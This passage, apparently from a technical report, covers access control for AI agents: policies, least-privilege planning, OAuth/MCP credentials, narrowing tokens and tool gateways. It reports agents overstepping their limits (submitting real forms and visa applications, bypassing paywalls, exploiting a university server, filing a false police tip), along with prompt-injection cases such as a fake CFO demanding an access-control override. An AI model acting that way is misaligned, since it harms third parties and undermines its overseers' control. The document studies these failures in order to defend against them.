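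Some bad payments would still get through. The agent could pay for goods that never arrived, because the policy doesn't mention deliveries. Many accounts departments prevent this by checking the invoice against the order and a delivery record. If the warehouse keeps such records, one more REFUSE line would add that check to the policy. The policy also can't stop a dishonest employee who gets a friend's firm onto the register and raises a false order for it, because the false records would pass every check.

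### Rules by hand, from the task or from a plan

Writing a policy by hand is reasonable for an agent that always does the same job, but less practical for a general assistant that might book travel and then edit a contract. Zhou and Zhang survey systems, including AgentSpec, Conseca and MiniScope, that get their rules in different ways.

AgentSpec lets people write rules that take effect when a particular event occurs, such as a request to pay in the accounts policy. This method relies on the rule's author expressing the intention correctly and on the facts in the rule being accurate. If somebody programs paid_today to leave out unconfirmed payments, the software will apply the $5,000 limit as written and the company will still overspend. The rule's author is also limited to facts that the software can observe, so the delivery check depends on the warehouse keeping records.

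Conseca derives a policy from the task, using only context that someone has marked as trusted. If the clerk types "pay what we owe Harlow Paper", such a system could limit the agent to Harlow's invoices and account during that task. The handwritten policy can't do this because its author didn't know what the clerk would ask for. Restricting the context also reduces the problem of untrusted text that arose with the browser agent on GitLab.

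This method works only if the designated context is trustworthy and the person who set the task had the authority to set it. If a clerk requested an unauthorized payment to a friend's firm, for example, the method would produce a policy that allows it.

Even a trustworthy source may have authority over only some decisions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner contact, and a trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice. The agent then retrieves a document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The directory entry helps the agent carry out what the user has already permitted, but copying in Bob would require a wider permission, which only someone with the authority to widen the grant should be able to give. A system that derives policies has to distinguish information that helps the agent use a permission from instructions that would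 widen it, even when both are relevant to the task.

MiniScope selects permissions to cover a plan that the agent proposes. These can fit the plan closely, but only if the available permissions are narrow enough. If the payment service offers only a "full access" permission, an agent that needs to make a $40 payment will also be able to issue refunds and add new payees. MiniScope also depends on the plan being a sensible way to do the task.

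The company could combine these methods by keeping the handwritten policy as an outer limit and having a system derive a narrower one for each task. The agent could then do only what both policies allow. A mistake in the derived policy might block useful work or fail to narrow the agent's access, but it couldn't give the agent more access than the finance manager had allowed. Zhou and Zhang's survey compares the systems' assumptions and what they control, but not their error rates, so it doesn't show which of the three is most reliable in practice.

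Some requests will fall outside any set of rules. Janus, another system in the survey, applies the user's standing rules first and passes any calls those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. This keeps the agent working but takes the user's attention. Other researchers try to predict what a user would choose, which reduces interruptions but works only as well as the predictions.

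### Least privilege begins with the plan

MiniScope's dependence on the plan reflects a more general problem. Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task needs, but those permissions depend on how the agent decides to do it. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan.

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent which suppliers the company owes most, and the agent considers two plans:

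- π₁: export the whole invoice archive, including bank details, upload it to an outside analysis service and read the totals there.
- π₂: read the unpaid invoices and add them up by supplier.

Suppose also that the standard connection to the analysis service includes permission to delete files and publish results. A tool that trims permissions would remove both, because π₁ uses neither. It would have to leave the following:

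A(π₁) = {read the whole archive, read bank details, upload to the analysis service}

Here A(π) means the permissions that plan π requires. Trimming can go no further, since π₁ fails without any one of these. Yet the agent would still send years of invoices and bank details to another company in order to answer a question that needs neither. The other plan requires much less:

A(π₂) = {read unpaid invoices}

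Zhou and Zhang express the search for a better plan in one line:

find π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

The goal is g, and Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that achieve it to at least quality q. G is the set of permissions available under the current grant. The symbol ⊆ means that every permission in A(π) must also be in G. In the example, A(π₂) is within the accounts policy and A(π₁) is not, because the policy doesn't allow uploads. If both plans get the totals right, the agent should choose π₂.

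Without the quality threshold, the agent could choose a plan that reads nothing and guesses the totals, since that plan satisfies A(π) ⊆ G for any grant. If no adequate plan fits within the grant, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a less complete result or ask the user to clarify the task. It shouldn't start by asking for the access π₁ needs, because the finance manager would then see only the intrusive option and might think the task required it.

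A plan can satisfy the formula without following least privilege. If the grant allowed uploads to any service, both plans would pass. Zhou and Zhang say that the choice among plans that fit should also consider how much access and disclosure each involves, its cost, and the effort it requires from the user. Sometimes these criteria don't produce a single ranking. One plan may need to read sensitive files on the company's machine while another sends less sensitive data to an outside firm, and which is better depends on the company's priorities. In that case, they recommend showing the user the plans that fit and their trade-offs.

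There are also practical difficulties. If the model proposes the candidate plans, it may never propose the one that needs the least access. Working out A(π) requires knowing what each tool does, including whether it passes data to other services. And an agent often can't tell which permissions a plan needs until it has explored the task. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first, then choosing a plan, and treating any further access as a separate request. This could mean letting the accounts agent see how many invoices there are and what fields they contain before it opens any.

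They support choosing plans this way with reasoning and worked examples, but not with a trial measuring how much it reduces access. The reasoning is convincing, because a method that takes the plan as fixed cannot reveal that a different plan would have needed less access.

### When agents could do more than anyone had authorised

Two disclosures in 2026 concerned agents that were able to do more than they were authorised to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed one on 4 August. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 network access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI said that the model did not escape its sandbox and that it found no resulting real-world harm.

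The intact sandbox offers only limited reassurance, because the researchers had opened the network connection themselves and the model didn't need to break out to reach the internet. "Internet access" is also a very broad permission, covering both reading a software manual and logging in to a stranger's server. A policy for such a test would need to name the sites the agent may contact and what it may do on each.

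The other disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), appeared on 9 October. Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, which it began doing in July. A passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) explains that the review started with cybersecurity evaluations and then extended to many other situations in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found no further incidents as severe as the break-ins that Anthropic had already reported over the summer, so Anthropic went on to look for less serious ones. Search Engine Journal, a trade site about web search, describes several of them:

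| Model | Task or limit | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased research model | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stop before the final submission of a form | Submitted several times, expecting another confirmation page |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Work with two public government data sites that charge for some access | Reached the data without paying, once in an evaluation and once in internal use |
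| Claude Mythos Preview | Use a university's public analysis tool | Exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server after the tool returned an error |
| Several models, including Claude Opus 5 | Stay within length limits on a tool that fetches web pages | Used link-shortening services to get around the limits |

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which suggests that a policy should give the agent an acceptable way to stop, as the accounts policy does by letting the agent flag an invoice. Persistence doesn't explain every case in the table, though. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission and apparently misjudged which page was the last. A clearer instruction might have helped, but a check outside the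 model (discussed in a later section) would not have depended on Haiku's reading of the page.

The best-known case had a different cause. On 18 July 2026, Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Haiku wrote in the site's form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect, and that Haiku left the optional name and contact fields blank.

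Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive". But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions," Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted by The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Haiku was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change this view.

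The instructions listed prohibitions, and they failed in the way Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Their author had evidently thought about harmful submissions, but "destructive" describes the danger poorly. A false tip deletes nothing, but it can reach detectives and a victim's family, and its sender can't reliably take it back. Ranking effects by how hard they are to undo and how far they spread would have put a false tip near the top.

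Refusing every form submission would have been simple, but search boxes are often forms, so many harmless example tasks would have failed. Allowing submissions only on a reviewed list of sites would have defeated the purpose of choosing pages at random. It might have been better to run the test on saved copies of web pages, where the agent could submit anything without reaching anyone.

The police site's filter marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the company told the police that it had ended the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

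The US State Department separately said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Officials processed none of the applications. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that they were incomplete and dates one to May and 19 to August 2026, while PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. According to HuffPost, the White House's task force on AI described them as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since Anthropic was writing about consequences and the task force about permission. Nobody had authorised the agents to send those forms, whether or not anyone acted on them. But "fraudulent" implies an intent to deceive, which Anthropic disputes in its account of the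 police tip.

Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. In October it did the same for all its internal evaluations, until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. When Anthropic tested its new blocking measures on the reported cases, they stopped every one. This test was necessary but easy, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

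Disconnecting the tests from the live web is sensible because nobody can yet write good enough rules for what an agent may do there. But it makes the tests less realistic, since many useful agents have to work on the live web. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so a company whose agent fills in web forms still has to decide for itself which forms the agent may submit.

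## Giving agents identities and limited credentials

The accounts policy applies only to the accounts agent, so the company's services must be able to distinguish the agent's requests from a person's. They can't do this if the agent uses somebody's login, which is often the quickest way to connect it. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people now commonly let agents use their personal and work credentials.

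### Why an agent shouldn't borrow a login

If the finance manager lets the agent use her login, the agent can change suppliers' bank details, as she can, and the forged invoice from the first section could succeed. The accounts policy forbids the agent from making that change, but the supplier register applies the manager's permissions because it received her login.

The logs would also record everything the agent did under her name. Financial systems depend on non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that people can't credibly deny what they did. With a shared login, she could blame the agent for a payment she made, or be blamed for one the agent made. The company also couldn't cut off the agent's access without changing her password.

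An agent that runs on a user's computer under the user's account causes much the same problems, even if nobody types in a password for it. NIST acknowledges that many developers like working this way and suggests running such agents in a sandbox.

There are two main alternatives to acting as the user:

| | As the user | On the user's behalf | As a separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the service thinks is asking | The user | The agent, for the user | The agent |
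| Which permissions apply | All of the user's | The part of the user's permissions that the agent has received | The agent's own |
| Example | The agent signs in as the finance manager | The agent looks up invoices for the clerk | The agent pays invoices overnight |
| Main weakness | Nobody can separate the agent's actions from the user's | The agent can't do anything the user can't | A user may get the agent to do things the user can't |

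Having the agent act on the clerk's behalf works well for reading invoices. The clerk is allowed to read them, and an employee who isn't can't gain access by asking the agent. It doesn't work for payments, because the clerk has no payment rights to pass on, so the agent needs its own account with the payment service. That account brings back the risk of a confused deputy, so the payment rules have to be safe no matter who gives the instruction. The accounts policy mostly achieves this by requiring an open order that names the supplier. The payment service should still record who asked for each payment.

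Microsoft warns that teams often don't know which arrangement their agent uses until an incident, when the logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorised it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own account, with a stated purpose and a named person responsible for it. The account should stay the same from task to task, but any extra permissions should expire. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise treats each agent as a distinct identity that somebody has to manage throughout its life. Agents shouldn't share an account or secret, because the company then couldn't tell them apart or cut off just one.

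### One delegated request under OAuth

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to somebody's account without giving it their password. For example, it can let a printing website read a customer's online photos but not delete them.

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent at 10:00 which of Harlow Paper's invoices are unpaid. A typical exchange would go like this:

1. The agent's software contacts the invoice service and learns which authorisation server it uses. An authorisation server is a system that signs people in and issues tokens.
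2. The software opens that server's page in the clerk's browser and asks for permission to read invoices. It names the invoice service as the place where it will use the token.
3. The clerk signs in on that page and agrees. The agent never receives the password.
4. The authorisation server returns a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for a token.
5. The software sends the token to the invoice service with its request.

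The token might contain:

```
ISSUER      the company's authorisation server
USER        accounts clerk
CLIENT      accounts agent
AUDIENCE    invoice service
SCOPE       read invoices
EXPIRES     10:10
SIGNATURE   (made with the issuer's private key)
```

The invoice service checks the token's signature, confirms that the token is meant for this service and hasn't expired, and compares its scope with the request. It should also check the clerk's current permissions, because the token doesn't change if the clerk loses access to invoices at 10:05. Microsoft recommends that every service repeat such checks on each call rather than assume an earlier system made them.

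A ten-minute access token lasts long enough for this question but not for an agent that works through a backlog all afternoon. For longer tasks, OAuth provides a refresh token, a second credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens without asking the clerk again. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, expects refresh tokens to matter more for agents because agents can keep working long after the user's last message. It also recommends incremental authorisation, in which the software asks for further permissions only when the task needs them. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than a ten-minute token, so the software should store it where the model can't read it.

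Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that people often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth. The client keeps a private key and uses it to sign a fresh proof for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

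### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current version came out on 28 July 2026, builds on OAuth. In MCP's terms, the agent's software is a client and the invoice service is a server. The client acts for the person who owns the data, and an authorisation server signs people in and issues tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Two of MCP's rules ensure that a token works on only one server. The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. MCP also forbids "token passthrough", in which a server takes a client's token without checking who it was for and sends it on to another service. If the invoice service needs data from the purchase order service, it has to get a separate token. Without these rules, any server that the agent connected to could reuse the agent's token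 elsewhere.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several improvements in the July version. If an authorisation server includes its name in a response, the client must check that it matches the name of the server it expected before exchanging the authorisation code for a token. This makes it harder for a malicious server to trick the client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. A client must also keep separate credentials for each authorisation server. The new version discourages clients from registering automatically with each new authorisation server, and recommends instead that each client publish a document describing itself.

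However, these rules protect only the servers that follow them. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says that authorisation is optional in MCP and that developers still widely fail to implement the two rules about where a token may be used, although clients have had to name their target server since June 2025. WorkOS benefits if developers find this hard, but its claim is plausible because a connection works without the checks until somebody abuses it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so even a small share of careless developers could leave many servers exposed.

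### Identities for running programs

OAuth lets the invoice service identify which client is making a request, but the authorisation server also has to verify that the client really is the accounts agent. The client could prove this with a password stored in a file, but anyone who copied the file could then impersonate the agent.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, removes the need for a stored password. It gives each workload, meaning a running program, a name and a short-lived cryptographic document that proves the name. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, issues the document after checking facts about the program, such as which machine it runs on and which system account started it. SPIRE also renews the document automatically, so nobody has to copy a secret into the program's settings.

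A SPIFFE identity shows which program is running but not whom it is working for. If one program runs the accounts agent for both the clerk and the finance manager, its identity is the same in both conversations, so OAuth has to show which of them the agent is working for. SPIFFE also can't detect prompt injection, so an agent that reads a forged invoice still has a valid identity.

### NIST's proposed demonstration

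*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that NIST's cybersecurity centre show how existing standards could work for agents. The centre would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The standards under consideration include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. The paper invites comments on this possible project and sets no requirements.

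It also raises questions that the standards don't resolve. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Another is whether a user should be allowed to see the result when an agent combines data from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any of its parts.

The proposal covers agents that organisations run on their own systems. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, although these are harder to identify. An online shop, for example, has little control over its customers' agents, and if a customer has shared a password with an agent, the shop may be unable to tell them apart. NIST says the FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user.

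The paper drew more than 600 responses. *Back to the Future* followed in August, and in October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity that people can trace to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and products don't fully meet every principle.

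*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on 10 November, describes the demonstration project as "planned". Companies can already use many of the standards involved, but they don't yet have NIST's tested example of how to combine them for agents.

### Tokens that can only become narrower

When the backlog is large, the accounts agent might give part of the work to helper agents. If it shares its own token, each helper can do everything the token allows. Giving each helper a token with fewer permissions would be safer.

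*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for each tool call an agent wants to make. Every call must pass through a gateway that checks the token. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once.

An agent may pass on some of its authority by creating a new token for a helper. The new token must meet five conditions:

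a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

Here a is the action, r is the resource, b is the number of calls allowed, e is the expiry time and d is how many more times somebody can pass the authority on. The marked letters belong to the new token. Suppose the accounts agent has a token for 20 reads of unpaid invoices, which expires at 10:10 and has d = 2. It could give a helper five reads until 10:05, with d = 1. The helper could then pass on some of those reads, but whoever received them would have d = 0 and couldn't pass them on.

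The gateway checks the whole chain, from the last token back to the one the policy engine issued. If the helper changes the limit in its token from five reads to 50, the signature no longer matches. If it signs a new token for 50 reads, that token fails the comparison with its parent.

Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey use other designs. CAPMAS uses macaroons, a type of token to which any holder can add conditions. Each new condition changes a cryptographic code at the end of the token, and the holder can't reverse that change to remove the condition.

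Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two standard collections of prompt injection attacks, containing about 2,000 attacked tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in either collection. They ran each test only once, and they assumed that the policy was correct and that attackers couldn't bypass the gateway. AgentCap also checked where important values in each tool call came from, so this result doesn't measure the benefit of narrower tokens alone.

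Narrowing can't fix a first token that was too broad. The five conditions also compare each new token only with its parent, so on their own they would let the accounts agent give all 20 reads to each of two helpers.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Some services accept only a broad, long-lived key. If the company's bank works this way, the company can give the key to an intermediary rather than to the agent. The agent asks the intermediary to pay $400 to Harlow Paper for a particular order. The intermediary checks the request, adds the bank key and sends the payment.

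Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credential.

Prompt injection can't make an agent reveal a key it has never had. But the agent can still ask for a bad payment, so the intermediary has to check each request before carrying it out. If the intermediary sends whatever the agent requests, it becomes a confused deputy. The company also needs to remove other copies of the key, because NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

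An agent might also ask for a secret. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets software request more information from the user during a task. Software can use it to ask which of two suppliers the clerk meant, but could also use it to ask for the clerk's password. MCP includes a warning to developers not to use elicitation for sensitive information.

### When the token leaves out part of the policy

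A restriction can be lost as it passes from one component to another, even when every component works correctly. Zhou and Zhang show this with the report for Alice from the previous section. Suppose the user allows the agent to send one approved summary, S, to Alice once. The written policy records this correctly, but the system that issues the token has only a general permission for email, so the token's scope is "send mail".

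The agent then reads a document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The mail service checks the token and finds that its signature is genuine, it hasn't expired and its scope covers sending mail, so the service sends the summary to Bob. The service made no mistake, because it had no information about Alice.

Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules this out:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Every effect that the controls allow must lie within the approved policy, which can be written as α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Here P is the policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls would allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as who received which message, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits.

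In the example, the two sides look like this:

- ⟦P⟧ = {send nothing; send S to Alice once}
- α(ℰ(M(P))) = {send any messages to anyone until the token expires}

The second set contains "send S to Bob", which isn't in the first, so the condition fails. Sending S to Alice twice would also violate the condition. Either message would be fine by itself, so to catch the repetition, each item in the sets has to be a whole history of the agent's actions.

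The company could fix this by putting the missing details in the token. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a client ask for permissions more specific than "send mail". This helps only if the mail service reads and enforces those details. Otherwise, the company can give the mail token to a gateway that compares each message with the full policy, as the next section describes.

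A system that blocks all email also satisfies the condition, because sending nothing never violates the policy. The condition therefore enforces the restrictions but doesn't guarantee that the agent can do its job.

The function α can be hard to get right. If Alice's address turns out to be a mailing list, α has to include everyone on the list. When it isn't certain what a tool might do, α should include too many effects rather than too few. Zhou and Zhang suggest writing down each tool's possible effects in a form that software can compare with the policy. Somebody would have to keep these descriptions current. If the mail tool's supplier starts sending copies of messages to an outside company, the old description will be wrong even though the tool's name and inputs haven't changed.

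### Two helpers and one spending limit

The accounts agent may pay up to $5,000 a day without approval. Suppose it divides the backlog between two helpers and gives each a token with a daily limit of $5,000. Each helper pays ten orders of $500 and stays within its limit, but together they spend $10,000. Neither token is broader than the accounts agent's own, so both pass a check that compares each token with its parent.

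The company could give each helper $2,500. This is simple and safe, but one helper may run out while the other has money left. A shared counter would instead let either helper spend whatever remains.

The counter has to check the total and reserve the money in one step. Suppose the day's total is $4,600 and both helpers want to pay $400. If they read the total at the same moment, each calculates that its payment would bring the total to exactly $5,000. Both payments go through, and the company has spent $5,400. The payment service should instead do this:

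```
total = confirmed + reserved

RESERVE(payment_id, amount)     as one indivisible step:
    if payment_id is on record      return its status
    if total + amount > $5,000      ask the finance manager
    otherwise                       add amount to reserved
                                    and record payment_id

AFTER THE BANK REPLIES:
    paid        move amount from reserved to confirmed
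    not paid    subtract amount from reserved
    no reply    leave amount in reserved
```

Whichever helper reaches the counter first reserves the last $400. The other then finds a total of $5,000, so its request goes to the finance manager.

If a helper gets no reply and retries with the same payment_id, the service recognises the payment and doesn't make it twice. Ordinary software usually repeats a failed request exactly, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, perhaps by splitting the payment in two or using another tool. The identifiers will then no longer match, but the accounts policy's limit on each order would still refuse two new payments of $200 on a $400 order that the agent may already have paid. The service has to check and reserve the order's total in the same step as the daily total.

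The counter belongs in the payment service or in a gateway that handles every payment. An MCP session would be the wrong place for it, because two helpers could have separate sessions, and the July version of MCP removed protocol-level sessions. A service can check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but it must consult the counter to check how much of the limit remains. The drawback is that if the counter is unavailable, the safe response is to stop automatic payments until it returns. The limit also doesn't apply to payments that bypass the counter, such as those made with a company card saved in a web browser.

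## Checking each action before it runs

A gateway, like the one that could keep the summary from going to Bob, is an enforcement point that all of an agent's tool calls pass through. The agent only proposes a call, and the call runs only if the gateway allows it.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the accounts agent has read an invoice from Harlow Paper and wants to pay it.

1. The agent proposes pay(order 3107, supplier 88, $480). At this stage the call is only text, and no money has moved.
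2. The gateway checks the agent's token to find out which agent is calling and for whom.
3. The gateway looks up the order and the supplier in the company's own records.
4. It evaluates the policy.
5. If the policy allows the call, the gateway reserves the money and sends the payment. If the policy refuses it, the gateway returns the reason to the agent. If the policy requires approval, the gateway holds the call and contacts the finance manager.
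6. The gateway records the call, the facts it looked up and the decision.

Here is how three calls would turn out on a day when the agent has already paid $1,900:

| Proposed payment | What the records show | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 to Harlow Paper, order 3107 | Open order for $480, nothing paid on it yet | No REFUSE or ASK rule applies | Allow |
| $2,400 to Harlow Paper, order 3112 | Open order for $2,400, nothing paid on it yet | ASK if the order's price is over $500 | Ask |
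| Any sum to Brightside Supplies | No such supplier on the register | REFUSE if the supplier is not on the register | Refuse |

The gateway would block even a $1 payment to Brightside, and the finance manager would get no request to approve it. If Brightside is a genuine new supplier, she has to add it to the register first. This stops her from hastily accepting a new payee when she thinks she is only approving a payment.

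The lookup in step 3 is easy to get wrong. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control system in which each application supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it reads up to mid-February, an agent allowed to see only January will also see two weeks of February. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions the biggest practical limitation of their system.

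Agents sometimes look for a way round a restriction, so the refusal message should give the reason and the permitted alternative, which here is to flag the invoice for the clerk. If the finance manager takes three hours to approve a payment, the gateway should check the payment against the policy again before paying, in case somebody has closed the order in the meantime.

### Hiding tools and refusing calls

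A gateway can also limit the agent before it proposes any action. When the agent's software requests a list of tools, the gateway can leave out the ones the agent isn't allowed to use, so their descriptions never reach the model.

The gateway still has to check every call, because a model can name a tool that wasn't on its list. It might invent a plausible name or get one from an injected instruction. Hiding also works only on whole tools, so it can't separate the $480 and $2,400 payments, which use the same tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system with a defence that picks a set of tools for each task and removes the rest. The tool filter let more attacks through and completed less work, because it ignored the arguments of each call and could only block a tool completely or let an attacker use it freely.

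An agent can't ask for permission to use a tool it can't see. The accounts agent never needs to edit bank details, so the company can hide the tool for editing them. The agent does need to make payments, so the company should show it the payment tool and check each payment before it goes through.

### Instructions compared with a proxy

Some developers restrict tool use only by telling the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with a proxy between an agent and its MCP tools. The test used a registry of 507 tools based on services such as Stripe and Slack, and 200 tasks in which the agent had no permission to use the most relevant tool. Each task named the forbidden operation, only implied it, claimed special authority, or led up to it with a harmless request.

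Each model did every task under three conditions. Without filtering, it saw between 71 and 182 tools and got no guidance. With the instruction, it saw the same tools plus a list of the permitted ones and a ban on all others. Behind the proxy, it saw only permitted tools. These are the shares of tasks in which it chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No filtering | Instruction | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
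| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority were especially effective. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Haiku chose the refund tool. Haiku chose a forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks without guidance and in 22% with the instruction.

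The rates without filtering are weak evidence that models disobey. Nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden in that condition, although the abstract says they chose forbidden tools at these rates "even when explicitly instructed not to". The test also forced them to choose a tool. The rates with the instruction are more informative, but 37% is the worst model's result with the only prompt Uppala tried, and a better prompt or a newer model might lower that rate.

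Forcing the models to choose a tool probably raised some of these rates too. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the instruction, Haiku declined 99% of the time, but Qwen declined only 35% of the time. Behind the proxy, Qwen declined 86% of the time, so hiding the forbidden tools helped the model that was worst at following the instruction.

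The zeros in the table follow from the design, since no model can choose a tool that isn't on its list. This guarantee assumes that the system issuing the agent's tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. It doesn't cover an agent that passes the job to another agent with broader permissions. It also covers only the choice of tool, so someone posing as the finance chief could still persuade an agent that is allowed to issue refunds to issue one it shouldn't.

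The proxy typically added about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, and it never rejected a permitted call. With the proxy, Llama's completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 73.6% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%.

Even so, many security rules exist only as instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research on the rule files that people write for agents. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the software around the model.

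### Four systems that check calls differently

Researchers have built gateways that check quite different things about a call. We can compare four of them using the $480 payment to Harlow Paper.

Progent checks the tool's name and arguments. A rule might allow a payment only if it goes to supplier 88 and is at most $480. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent has to open the email to find out that it needs to read other messages and post a summary to Slack.

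Letting a model rewrite the rules would be risky without a further check. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove facts about logical conditions, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′:

- If every call that P′ allows was already allowed by P, the change takes effect automatically.
- If P′ allows any new call, the change needs approval.

If an injected instruction fools the model that writes the policy, it still can't widen the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of changes needed approval on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data.

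AC4A checks access to resources rather than tools, so the same permission applies whether the agent reaches a calendar through software or through a web page. It allows a call only if the agent's permissions together cover everything the call needs. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. AC4A does not yet support conditions on amounts. It could limit the accounts agent to paying Harlow Paper, but it could distinguish a $480 payment from a $2,400 one only if somebody defined small and large payments as separate resources.

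AgentCap, whose tokens the previous section described, also checks where the payee's name came from. If the name appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted, such as an invoice, AgentCap blocks the payment. If the clerk typed "pay what we owe Harlow Paper", the name has a trusted source and the payment can go ahead.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal. In Suresh and Gao's sample policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and since each normal action closes 1% of the remaining gap between the score and 1, the agent would need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. If it retried the payment before then, it would be refused again and its score would fall further. A company using these settings would want its policy to rarely refuse legitimate calls.

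SEAgent checks the path of information that led to a call. People label the agents, tools and databases in advance (the next section explains labels), and SEAgent blocks a sensitive action if unvetted material came earlier on the path. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it to stop a malicious web-browsing agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door. But under their standard rules, SEAgent would block every payment by the accounts agent, because all its invoices come from outside the company. To avoid this, the company would have to change the labels or have SEAgent ask a person instead of blocking the payment.

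The results below come from the systems' own developers. ASB and InjecAgent are two more benchmarks that test agents against injected instructions, while API-Bank measures whether an agent makes the right tool calls.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo: 39.9% to 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or no loss of completed tasks |
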